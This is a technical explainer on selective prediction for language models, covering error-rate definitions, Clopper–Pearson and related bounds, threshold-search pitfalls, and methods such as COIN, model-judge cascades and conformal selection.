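Letting a classifier abstain goes back to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out Chow's rule for two labels. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the rule abstains. These results assume that the true probabilities are known, which they never are for a language model.

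El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its usual definitions and asked whether a system could guarantee zero errors on the cases it accepts. They assumed that some rule in a known collection classifies every case correctly. The system answers only if all the rules that fit its training data agree. For a finite collection, the share of cases it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For certain infinite collections, such as all linear classifiers, some data distributions force the system to reject everything. Language-model question answering has no such collection of rules.

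In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) kept a trained image classifier fixed, ranked its answers by confidence, and let the user limit the error rate of the accepted ones. This required neither true probabilities nor a perfect rule. They preferred an error limit to Chow's costs, which are often hard to specify, for instance when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, their classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With a 1% limit and δ = 0.1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

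Language-model systems follow the same pattern when they add a threshold to a fixed model instead of training the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came mostly from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

Papers on selective prediction use "coverage" to mean the acceptance rate. A system with "90% coverage" in this sense answers 90% of questions, and any number of those answers may be wrong. In conformal prediction, "90% coverage" means that 90% of prediction sets contain a correct answer. Some papers use both senses, including *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The error rate among accepted answers also has several names, including "selective risk",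 "selected risk" and "selection-conditioned error rate".

### Five error probabilities

A promise of "at most 10% errors" could refer to any of five quantities.

The **miss probability** is the probability that a prediction set contains no correct answer, which equals one minus coverage. It describes the whole set rather than any single answer.

The **accepted-and-wrong probability**, P(accepted and wrong), is the share of all questions asked that get a wrong answer. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) bound this quantity, which they call the hallucination risk, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses "hallucination rate" in the same sense.

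**Accepted-answer error rate, averaged over calibration sets.** This is

P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted),

where both probabilities are averages over the random draw of the calibration set as well as the new question. *LEC* targets this quantity, as do Wang, Ye and colleagues.

Once calibration has produced a threshold t, the error rate among accepted answers, P(wrong | score ≤ t), is fixed but unknown. The guarantee is that this rate exceeds α for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv offer this kind of guarantee, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) for question answering.

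The **false discovery rate** applies to a batch of questions. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) defines it as the average of V / max(1, R), where R is the number of answers the system accepts from the batch and V is the number of those that are wrong. The max(1, R) makes the fraction zero when the system accepts no answers.

| Quantity | What the average covers | What counts as an error | Value if the system never answers |
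|---|---|---|---|
| Miss probability | Calibration sets and all new questions | A set with no correct answer | 100% if every set is empty |
| Accepted-and-wrong probability | Calibration sets and all new questions | A wrong answer that the system gives | 0% |
| Accepted-answer error rate, averaged | Calibration sets and accepted answers | A wrong answer among those accepted | Undefined |
| Accepted-answer error rate, chosen threshold | Answers accepted at that threshold | A wrong answer among those accepted | Undefined |
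| False discovery rate | Calibration sets and whole batches | The wrong share of a batch's accepted answers | 0% |

The last column matters because a model can avoid all mistakes by refusing every question, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. The error rate among accepted answers is undefined when none can be accepted. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, make no claim about the error rate in that case, while *Certified by Abstention* (2026) sets it to zero. Users can't learn from either choice how often the system will answer. Yu and Liu therefore guarantee a minimum acceptance rate together with the error limit, and their method reports failure if it cannot certify both.

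### "Accepted and wrong" can be low when accepted answers are bad

The accepted-and-wrong probability is the product of two numbers:

P(accepted and wrong) = acceptance rate × accepted-answer error rate.

If a system accepts 20% of questions and gets half of them wrong, only 10% of all questions receive a wrong answer, but a user who receives an answer has a 50% chance of being misled. Wrong answers as a share of all questions can never exceed the error rate among accepted answers, so limiting that error rate to 10% also limits wrong answers to 10% of all questions. A limit on wrong answers across all questions limits the error rate among accepted answers only if the acceptance rate has a guaranteed minimum. For example, if the system is certain to answer at least 20% of questions, limiting wrong answers to 2% of all questions ensures that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong.

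Jais comes close to the invented example in Mariya's medical study. If it answered only the 20% of English questions with the largest gaps between its top two options, it would get 44.8% of those wrong. Those wrong answers would make up only 9.0% of all the English questions, so the system would meet a 10% limit on "accepted and wrong".

The next table shows Qwen's results on the English questions as it answers more of them, starting with those with the largest gaps. Mariya reports the error rates in the second column, and the other two columns are calculated from those rates.

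| Share of questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Answered and wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong among the last fifth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 33.6% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 18.5% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| 100% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 65.1% |

Qwen could answer about 20% of the questions if at most 10% of its accepted answers were allowed to be wrong. If the 10% limit applied instead to the share of all questions that were accepted and answered wrongly, Qwen could answer more than 40%, but over a fifth of those answers would be wrong. These are measured rates, so a real guarantee would need some margin, and Qwen could probably answer fewer questions under it.

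Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues provide similar evidence for free text. They tested three ways of scoring answers from Google's Gemini Pro. For the "match count", the model compares the answer with each of ten further samples, and the score is the number that agree. The "expected match count" is the model's estimate of that number from a single prompt. The third score is the log-probability of the answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. The table gives some of the results for the expected match count and the log-probability. Its last column divides the average rate of answers that were both accepted and wrong by the average acceptance rate.

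| Benchmark | Score | Limit on accepted and wrong | Accepted and wrong | Acceptance rate | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | Expected match count | 5% | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences | Log-probability | 5% | 3.8% | 38.6% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA | Expected match count | 10% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA | Log-probability | 10% | 6.2% | 45.6% | 13.6% |
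| TriviaQA | Expected match count | 20% | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16.0% |

Every row meets its limit. On Temporal Sequences, the two scores gave nearly the same share of answers that were both accepted and wrong, but an accepted answer was almost twice as likely to be wrong when the score was log-probability. On TriviaQA, the error rate among accepted answers was twice the 10% limit, which a user could have mistaken for a limit on that rate.

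The Temporal Sequences rows are also uncertain because a language model judged whether the answers were correct. It made four mistakes on 100 pairs that the researchers checked by hand, and they estimate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured.

In the two TriviaQA rows for the expected match count, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% halved the share of accepted and wrong answers, but the error rate among accepted answers rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. The test set had only about 200 questions, so chance may explain the rise. However, a stricter threshold can raise this error rate if it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. It cannot raise the share of answers that are accepted and wrong.

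Conformal risk control, the extension of conformal prediction that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used, relies on this one-way behaviour. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the method can fail arbitrarily badly without it. A developer therefore cannot take a procedure that controls how often an answer is both accepted and wrong, apply it to the error rate among accepted answers, and keep the guarantee.

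In the same experiments, the system abstained on every question when the score was the match count, which runs from zero to ten, the limit was 10%, and calibration used 300 or 800 TriviaQA questions. Even the answers with ten matches probably included too many mistakes, and no stricter threshold was possible because ten is the highest count. Because the system accepted no answers, the measured share of accepted and wrong answers was 0%, which is within the limit.

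### Coverage can hold when no answer is good enough

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the sets for the easier half have one option and are right 80% of the time, while the sets for the harder half list all four options, so coverage is 90%. We also assume that the uncertainty score is the same for all 500 easier questions, and that the model's top answer on the harder questions is no better than a guess.

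A selective system with this score can accept everything and be wrong on 47.5% of its answers, accept the easier half and be wrong on 20%, or accept nothing. Accepting a random subset of the easier half would not help, because 20% of those answers would still be wrong on average. The system therefore cannot give any answers if the user wants at most 10% of accepted answers to be wrong. If the limit is instead wrong answers on 10% of all questions, the system can answer the whole easier half, which gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 questions.

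A better score would let the system answer more questions without any change to the model's answers. If the score could split the easier half into 250 questions with 10% wrong and 250 with 30% wrong, the system could answer the first group. Any score, however poor, can give coverage, because the sets can grow until enough of them contain a correct answer. With single answers, the only way to reduce the error rate is to identify the wrong ones and withhold them.

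Good single answers do not guarantee useful sets either. Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly with full confidence and does no better than chance on the rest, where its confidence is low. A selective system could answer those 300 questions without error. To reach 90% coverage, the sets for the other 700 questions would have to include 600 correct answers, which takes 2,400 options when each has a one-in-four chance of being correct. The average set across all 1,000 questions would contain 2.7 options.

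### An average over calibration sets or a promise about one threshold

As with coverage, a single calibration set can give a worse result than the average. Suppose that nine out of ten possible calibration sets lead to a threshold that accepts 50% of questions with 8% of the answers wrong. The tenth leads to a looser threshold that accepts 80% with 20% wrong. Averaged over calibration sets, the accepted-answer error rate is

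(0.9 × 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.20) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.052 / 0.53, or 9.8%.

The system meets a 10% limit on the average error rate, but one developer in ten gets a threshold with a 20% error rate, which lasts until someone recalibrates. A guarantee with δ = 5% would not allow this, because the probability of getting a threshold that exceeds the limit could be at most 5%, and here it is 10%.

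The ratio also gives more weight to calibration sets whose thresholds accept more answers. It is therefore the error rate of accepted answers pooled over many developers, not the average of the developers' separate error rates. A developer whose threshold accepts nothing does not affect the ratio.

An error rate that stays within a limit with high confidence can still exceed that limit on average. Suppose 95% of calibration sets give thresholds at which 10% of accepted answers are wrong, and the other 5% give thresholds at which 40% are wrong, all with the same acceptance rate. The guarantee then holds at a 10% limit with 95% confidence, but the average error rate is 11.5%.

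The true error rate at a single threshold can be very uncertain. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example from another field, a memorization test that sets its threshold on control data. The guarantee on the test's false-positive rate holds on average over control samples. For the particular sample used, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.032% to 0.205%, a more than sixfold range.

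To tell which kind of guarantee a theorem gives, readers have to check which data its confidence level, 1 − δ, refers to. The certificate from Wang, Ye and colleagues holds with confidence 1 − δ over some preliminary data, but the error rate it bounds is still an average over the final calibration set.

### How the false discovery rate depends on the batch

Take the system that accepts 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong, and keep its threshold fixed. If the questions are independent, the expected wrong share of any batch with at least one accepted answer is 50%. Batches with none count as zero. The false discovery rate is therefore

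0.5 × (1 − 0.8^m),

where m is the number of questions in the batch.

| Questions in the batch | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 33.6% |
| 10 | 44.6% |
| 20 | 49.4% |

The false discovery rate equals the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong when the batch contains one question, and it approaches the error rate among accepted answers as the batch grows. The rate changes with batch size even when the system, threshold and answers stay the same, so it means little without the batch size and the probability that no answer in the batch is accepted.

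In an extreme case, a system could accept nothing from nine batches out of ten and only wrong answers from the tenth. Its false discovery rate would be 10%, even though it never gave a right answer. The rate makes more sense as a measure when a batch nearly always yields many selections. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) credits Jin and Candès with a procedure that uses conformal p-values to control the false discovery rate. It gives drug discovery as a use, where a laboratory follows up a list of candidates and can tolerate some failures.

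### What a user still does not know about an accepted answer

Suppose a system guarantees that at most 10% of its accepted answers are wrong. For a user who receives one of these answers, the guarantee implies at least a 90% chance that it is right only if the user knows nothing that distinguishes it from the other answers the system accepts.

The uncertainty score itself usually distinguishes them. *Certified by Abstention* separates the error rate of all answers beyond a threshold from the error rate of answers exactly at it. In Qwen's results above, the system that answers 40% of the questions gets 21.7% of those answers wrong, but 33.6% of the less certain half. A user whose question only just passed the threshold faces a risk of error well above the average, and the accept-or-abstain decision does not show which questions only just passed.

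The error rate among accepted answers can also vary with the subject of the question, as coverage can. Suppose a system accepts 450 answers about common diseases, of which 4% are wrong, and 50 about rare diseases, of which 64% are wrong. In total, 18 + 32 = 50 of the 500 answers are wrong, or 10%. A doctor with a question about a rare disease would do better to ignore the system. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) analyses this problem for programs that read data from documents. A single threshold for all fields controls only the average error rate across them, so the accepted values in one field can have a much higher error rate.

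The guarantee also does not limit the number of mistakes in any particular set of accepted answers, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) points out for image classification. If the true error rate is exactly 10% and a user receives 20 independent answers, there is about a 32% chance that three or more (at least 15%) are wrong, even though the system is working as promised.

Some of the wrong answers that the system accepts will look like the safest ones. A misconception that the model repeats in every sample has the lowest possible semantic entropy, so any threshold that accepts answers at all will accept it. Calibration counts these errors, and if they are too common, the system can end up abstaining on every question. But calibration cannot separate them from correct answers that the model repeats just as consistently, because both get the same score.

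## How does a confidence bound set the acceptance threshold?

The simplest way to set an acceptance threshold is to find the most lenient one at which no more than 10% of the accepted calibration answers are wrong. The true error rate at that threshold will exceed 10% about half the time, because a calibration set is roughly as likely to understate the rate as to overstate it. COIN, which Wang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds a safety margin. From the calibration answers it computes an upper limit that the true error rate probably does not exceed, and it requires this limit to be at most α. Calibration has three steps:

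1. For a threshold t, count the accepted calibration answers, m, and the wrong answers among them, w.
2. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate from m, w and δ.
3. Keep the largest threshold whose bound is at most α.

The method is meant to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error rate at the chosen threshold is at most α. The paper calls this rate the false discovery rate, although it does not depend on a batch.

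### The Clopper–Pearson bound

If the true error rate at a threshold is R, the number of wrong answers among m accepted ones follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest R for which

P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) ≥ δ.

The bound is the highest error rate that would still produce w or fewer errors among m calibration answers with probability at least δ. Software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w. The true error rate can exceed the bound only if the calibration answers contained unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ.

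When no accepted answer is wrong, the condition becomes (1 − R)^m ≥ δ and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m). To bring it down to α, the system needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.10, the minimum is 2.996/0.105 = 28.4, so the system needs at least 29 accepted calibration answers. With α = 0.05, it needs 59. These counts assume that all the accepted answers are correct, and each wrong answer raises the number needed.

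| Wrong answers among those accepted | Accepted answers needed for α = 10% | Accepted answers needed for α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 |

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration answers and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the bound is 9.5%, so the threshold passes at α = 10%. With 13 wrong answers, the bound is 10.1% and the threshold fails. The gap between the observed rate and the bound shrinks as the calibration set grows, so with 2,000 accepted answers and the same 6% error rate, the bound would be about 7%.

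### Why the answers have to be independent

The binomial formula applies when accepted answers are wrong independently of one another and with the same probability. Wang and colleagues justify using it by assuming that the questions are independent draws from one distribution. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the accepted questions are then independent draws from the accepted part of that distribution, so both conditions hold.

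Exchangeability is too weak an assumption for the confidence bound because it lets a shared cause make all the answers right or wrong together. Suppose a system takes every answer from one database, which has a 70% chance of being sound, making every answer right, and a 30% chance of being corrupt, making every answer wrong. The answers are exchangeable, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. Yet 70% of the time, 29 calibration answers will contain no errors and give a bound below 10%, when the bound should fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. If the same database serves later questions, those answers will also be right, but the bound then applies to that database's error rate, not the overall 30% rate.

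Milder dependence is common in practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, used 2,331 answers that five models gave to the same 500 mathematics problems. When they counted each accepted problem once, however many answers it had, the bounds became wider. For example, if a system accepts five correct answers to each of 30 problems, treating them as 150 independent answers gives a bound of 2.0%, while counting 30 problems gives 9.5%. *Certified by Abstention* avoids this dependence by using only one answer per problem in each trial.

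### Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds

Wang and colleagues also offer a version of COIN that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is quicker to compute. Its bound is the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2m). For a given δ, this margin depends only on m, so it is no smaller for error rates near zero, even though they vary less by chance than rates near 50%. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance but adds a term that is large in small samples.

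*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests a third kind of bound, based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, answer by answer, that the error rate is below α. With α = 10% and a stake of half the current money, a right answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is α or higher, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. Reaching 20 units is therefore enough evidence to accept the threshold at δ = 0.05.

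*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses another variant, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines two inequalities. The table compares all five bounds at δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Upper limit for 12 wrong answers in 200 | Accepted answers needed for α = 10% if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 9.5% | 29 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 10.5% | 29 |
| Hoeffding | 14.7% | 150 |
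| Empirical Bernstein | 14.9% | 88 |
| Betting, with Kotte's limit on stakes | Depends on the order of the answers | At least 63 |

*Certified by Abstention* points out that when each answer is either right or wrong, no non-randomized test based on the error count is more powerful than Clopper–Pearson. In its experiments, neither the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound nor a betting bound accepted more answers than Clopper–Pearson in any of 21 combinations of model and uncertainty score.

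The other bounds are useful for answers that can earn partial credit, such as a list of names that is three-quarters right. Kotte included such tasks in a comparison of 716 settings, which combined six models, eight datasets, up to six scores and four risk levels between 5% and 20%. Hoeffding's bound gave an acceptable threshold in 51 settings, Bernstein's in 72 and the betting bound in 80. At a looser risk level of 30%, Hoeffding's bound gave one in 42 of 179 settings, the betting bound in 41 and Bernstein's in 35. Bernstein's bound did worst at this level because its extra term outweighed its advantage.

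*LEC*, by Wang and colleagues, allows a smaller margin because it limits only the average error rate over calibration sets.

### The trap in searching for a threshold

A 95% bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes is more likely to end up with one that passed by luck. For N independent tests, Angelopoulos and Bates give the chance of at least one false pass as 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is 64% for 20 tests at δ = 0.05. Tests of neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

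For example, suppose an uncertainty score is useless and the true error rate is just above 10% at every threshold. The developer ranks the calibration answers by score and recalculates the bound after each one. At least one threshold within the first 76 answers passes if the first 29 answers contain no errors, the first 46 at most one, the first 61 at most two, or the first 76 at most three. Each event has a probability just under 5%, but the probability that at least one occurs is about 10%, and it keeps rising as the developer checks more answers.

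The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, and the developer must fix those thresholds before looking at the calibration results. *I-CALM* (2026) sets its threshold this way, and Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to 23 candidate rules. The correction requires a larger margin. With 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05, each test uses a 0.25% level, and the minimum number of error-free answers for α = 10% rises from 29 to 57. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) describes a less conservative alternative that simulates how the errors at neighbouring thresholds vary together. Some papers make no correction. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected Clopper–Pearson bounds and states that it does not claim a finite-sample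 guarantee for the result.

### Scanning from strict to lenient

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction for multiple tests. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration results, usually from strict to lenient. The developer then tests each one at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The scan can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α only if it passes the first such threshold in the list. The calibration data do not affect which threshold this is, so the ordinary bound applies to it and the chance of passing it is at most δ. This holds even if the error rate rises and falls along the list, though the scan may then stop early and accept fewer answers than it could have.

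The scan's starting point matters because the strictest thresholds accept too few answers to pass. *Certified by Abstention* shows that a scan starting with nine accepted answers can never succeed for α below 23%, even at δ = 0.10. With α set to the model's overall error rate, starting instead at the first threshold that passed raised the mean acceptance rate to 43%, compared with 21% under the Bonferroni correction. But this method uses the calibration data to choose the starting point, so it has the same selection problem, and the paper notes that it has no proof of validity.

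The paper's own method fixes the thresholds using separate training data and chooses a starting point likely to accept enough answers. With α set to three-quarters of the model's overall error rate, it raised the mean acceptance rate from 5% under Bonferroni to 16%. Another valid option, from *Learn then Test*, is to start at several points in the list and divide δ among them.

The scan's starting point may also account for some of the difference between bounds in Kotte's comparison. Kotte scans a fixed grid from strict to lenient and skips thresholds that accept fewer than 20 calibration answers. With exactly 20 answers, Hoeffding's margin alone is 27 percentage points at Kotte's settings, so at risk levels of 20% or less, the Hoeffding scan fails immediately unless the first threshold it tests accepts many more.

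### Does COIN's proof cover its own search?

COIN's formula for the final threshold adds to step 3 the condition that every stricter threshold must also have a bound of at most α. This is equivalent to scanning from strict to lenient and stopping at the first failure. Wang and colleagues state that this removes the need for a Bonferroni correction, but their proof covers only a threshold fixed in advance, and they apply it to one selected using the calibration data. For the formula as written, the fixed-sequence argument justifies the guarantee for the selected threshold.

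The formula is often unusable if taken literally, though. A threshold that accepts a single answer has a bound of at least 95% at δ = 0.05, so it fails at any ordinary risk level. If every calibration answer has a different uncertainty score, the first threshold in the scan accepts only one answer, so the scan stops and the system accepts nothing.

On TriviaQA, COIN's default score probably avoids this problem because it is the semantic entropy of ten samples, which can take only a limited number of values. Many questions are likely to share the lowest value, zero, so even the strictest threshold would accept a large group. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-option questions, the default score is the entropy of the option probabilities, which can take almost any value. COIN still accepted most answers there, so the experiments presumably used a later starting point or took the largest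 threshold that passed. Elsewhere, the paper describes choosing the largest threshold with a bound of at most α.

Neither COIN's proof nor the fixed-sequence argument covers that simpler search. With thousands of calibration questions and a useful score, any excess over α is likely to be small, but the claimed 95% confidence is unproven. A developer can restore the 95% guarantee by choosing the starting threshold on separate data.

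### COIN's results

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on 10,956 CommonsenseQA questions and 2,000 TriviaQA questions, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and δ = 0.05. For TriviaQA, they counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was above 0.7. The table gives the error rates of accepted test answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when half or a tenth of the questions were used for calibration.

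| Risk level α | CommonsenseQA, half | CommonsenseQA, tenth | TriviaQA, half | TriviaQA, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 10.2% |
| 17% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 14.7% | 12.9% |
| 19% | 16.5% | 16.2% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| 21% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| 23% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

The error rates stay below α throughout, and the gap between them and α is wider when calibration data are scarce, as the formula predicts. On TriviaQA at α = 15%, the gap is 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 calibration questions and 4.8 with 200. On CommonsenseQA, the error rate levels off at 16.5% because by then the system accepts every answer.

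The paper reports the share of correct answers kept as an average over 100 random splits of the data, scoring a split as zero if its test error rate exceeds α. By this measure, COIN kept 85% of Qwen's correct CommonsenseQA answers at α = 15% and all of them at 19%. The 85% was 36 points more than conformal alignment, a method that screens a batch of answers together, kept at the same α. On TriviaQA, COIN's lead over conformal alignment reached 40 points at α = 19%.

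The zero scores make one result misleading. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at α = 25%, the Hoeffding version scored 92% and the Clopper–Pearson version 79%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is never higher than Hoeffding's, so on any given split it accepts at least as many answers, including correct ones. Its lower score must therefore come from splits scored as zero, and the 13-point difference means that at least 13% of the Clopper–Pearson splits exceeded α on the test questions. Wang and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that the choice of bound can improve retention.

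The guarantee may still have held, because the test error rate is only an estimate. With calibration and test sets of equal size, the test error rate would exceed α in about 12% of splits even if the bound worked as intended. But the result does show that an average error rate below α is weak evidence for a guarantee about 95% of calibration sets.

Wang and colleagues tested five vision-language models on the third benchmark, MMVet, which has only 218 questions about images. The longer version of the paper reports that average error rates again stayed below α but varied much more between splits. With half the questions used for calibration, the system sets its threshold from 109 answers. At α = 10%, a threshold that accepted all of them would be allowed only if at most five were wrong.

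### A cascade of model judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the same kind of bound to judging which of two texts people would prefer. Companies often use a language model as the judge because human ratings are expensive. A verdict is wrong if it differs from the human preference, or from the majority preference when several people rated the pair. The system accepts a judge's verdict if the judge's confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger, more expensive judge. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

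To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and average the probabilities it gives to each verdict. They set the thresholds as follows:

1. Calibrate the cheapest judge on all the calibration pairs, using the Clopper–Pearson bound with δ divided by the number of judges.
2. Remove the pairs on which this judge would give a verdict.
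3. Calibrate the next judge on the remaining pairs with the same share of δ, and continue to the last judge.

The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it is at most α if each judge's rate is at most α. The chance that at least one judge's error rate exceeds α is at most the sum of the judges' shares of δ, which is δ. With α = 10% and δ = 0.10, splitting δ equally among three judges raises the minimum number of error-free calibration pairs per judge from 22 to 33.

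The cascade consisted of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. In the main experiments, the target for agreement with people was 90% on summaries of Reddit posts and 85% on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The table gives results over 1,000 random splits, with 500 calibration pairs and δ = 0.10.

| Method | Summaries: acceptance rate | Summaries: splits meeting target | Chats: acceptance rate | Chats: splits meeting target |
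|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 always answers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with Clopper–Pearson bounds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold chosen without a margin, because it looked good enough on the calibration pairs, met the target only about half the time. The cascade met it in just over 90% of splits while accepting a similar share of pairs. On the chats, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

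With five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once, but about 40% less than asking it five times. With one prompt per judge and a target of 80%, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4 alone and accepted 77.6% of the chat pairs.

The proof in *Trust or Escalate* has the same gap as COIN's. Jung and colleagues define a scan from strict to lenient thresholds but prove the bound only for a fixed threshold. Their formula also requires every stricter threshold to pass, which the strictest ones rarely can.

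Some of the reported results are also hard to reconcile. At the 80% target, the one-prompt cascade's average agreement was 80.2%, yet 90.5% of splits met the target. GPT-4 without abstention averaged 77.8% but reached 80% in 13.9% of splits, which suggests that agreement varied by about two points between splits. With that much variation, a cascade averaging only 0.2 points above the target would normally meet it in little more than half the splits.

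## What can be guaranteed when a batch of answers is screened together?

COIN and *Trust or Escalate* fix their thresholds before new questions arrive. Conformal selection instead chooses its threshold after the whole batch has been scored, so a hospital with 500 model answers waiting for release can use all 500 scores to set it. The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, and requires only exchangeable data.

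Jin and Candès (2022) developed the method in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for tasks such as drug screening, where accepting one-option sets can fail badly. In their example, only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV. At 90% coverage, about 80% of the molecules whose prediction set contained only "active" were inactive. At 99% coverage, the figure was still above 35%.

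*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) adapted the method to language models and called an output "aligned" if it passes the correctness rule. The paper also shows why a user might prefer this method to prediction sets. When Gui, Jin and Ren ran Conformal Language Modeling on TriviaQA, more than 40% of the sets had at least four distinct answers. For nearly 30% of the questions, acceptable answers made up less than a fifth of the set.

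### Conformal p-values for single answers

Conformal alignment has five steps:

1. Divide the questions with known answers into a training part and a calibration set of n questions.
2. On the training part, fit a classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right, using features such as the agreement among sampled answers. Its prediction is the answer's correctness score.
3. Compute the correctness score of the model's answer to every calibration question and every new question.
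4. Give each new answer the p-value

 p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described below, to the p-values of the whole batch.

A small p-value means that few wrong calibration answers looked as good as this one. The numerator counts only wrong answers, but n includes the right ones too. For any t between 0 and 1,

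P(p ≤ t and the answer is wrong) ≤ t.

The proof is a rank argument, like the one for coverage. Suppose we rank the n calibration answers and the new one together, with the wrong answers first, from the highest correctness score to the lowest, and the right answers after them. If the new answer is wrong, its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1. Exchangeability makes the new answer equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability that it is both wrong and has a p-value of at most t is at most t. This holds no matter how poor the classifier is. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks ties.

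With an ordinary p-value, a wrong answer has at most a 5% chance of getting 0.05 or less. Conformal p-values have a weaker guarantee, and the chance can be higher. If 30 of 99 calibration answers are wrong, a new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of 31 places among the wrong ones. Five of those places give p ≤ 0.05, so the chance is 5/31, or about 16%.

### A batch of ten answers

For a batch of m answers, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, it accepts nothing.

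Suppose a batch has ten answers, 30 of the 99 calibration answers are wrong, and the user allows a false discovery rate of 10%.

| k | Correctness score | Wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit αk/m | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | no |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.94 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.93 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes |
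| 5 | 0.91 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | no |
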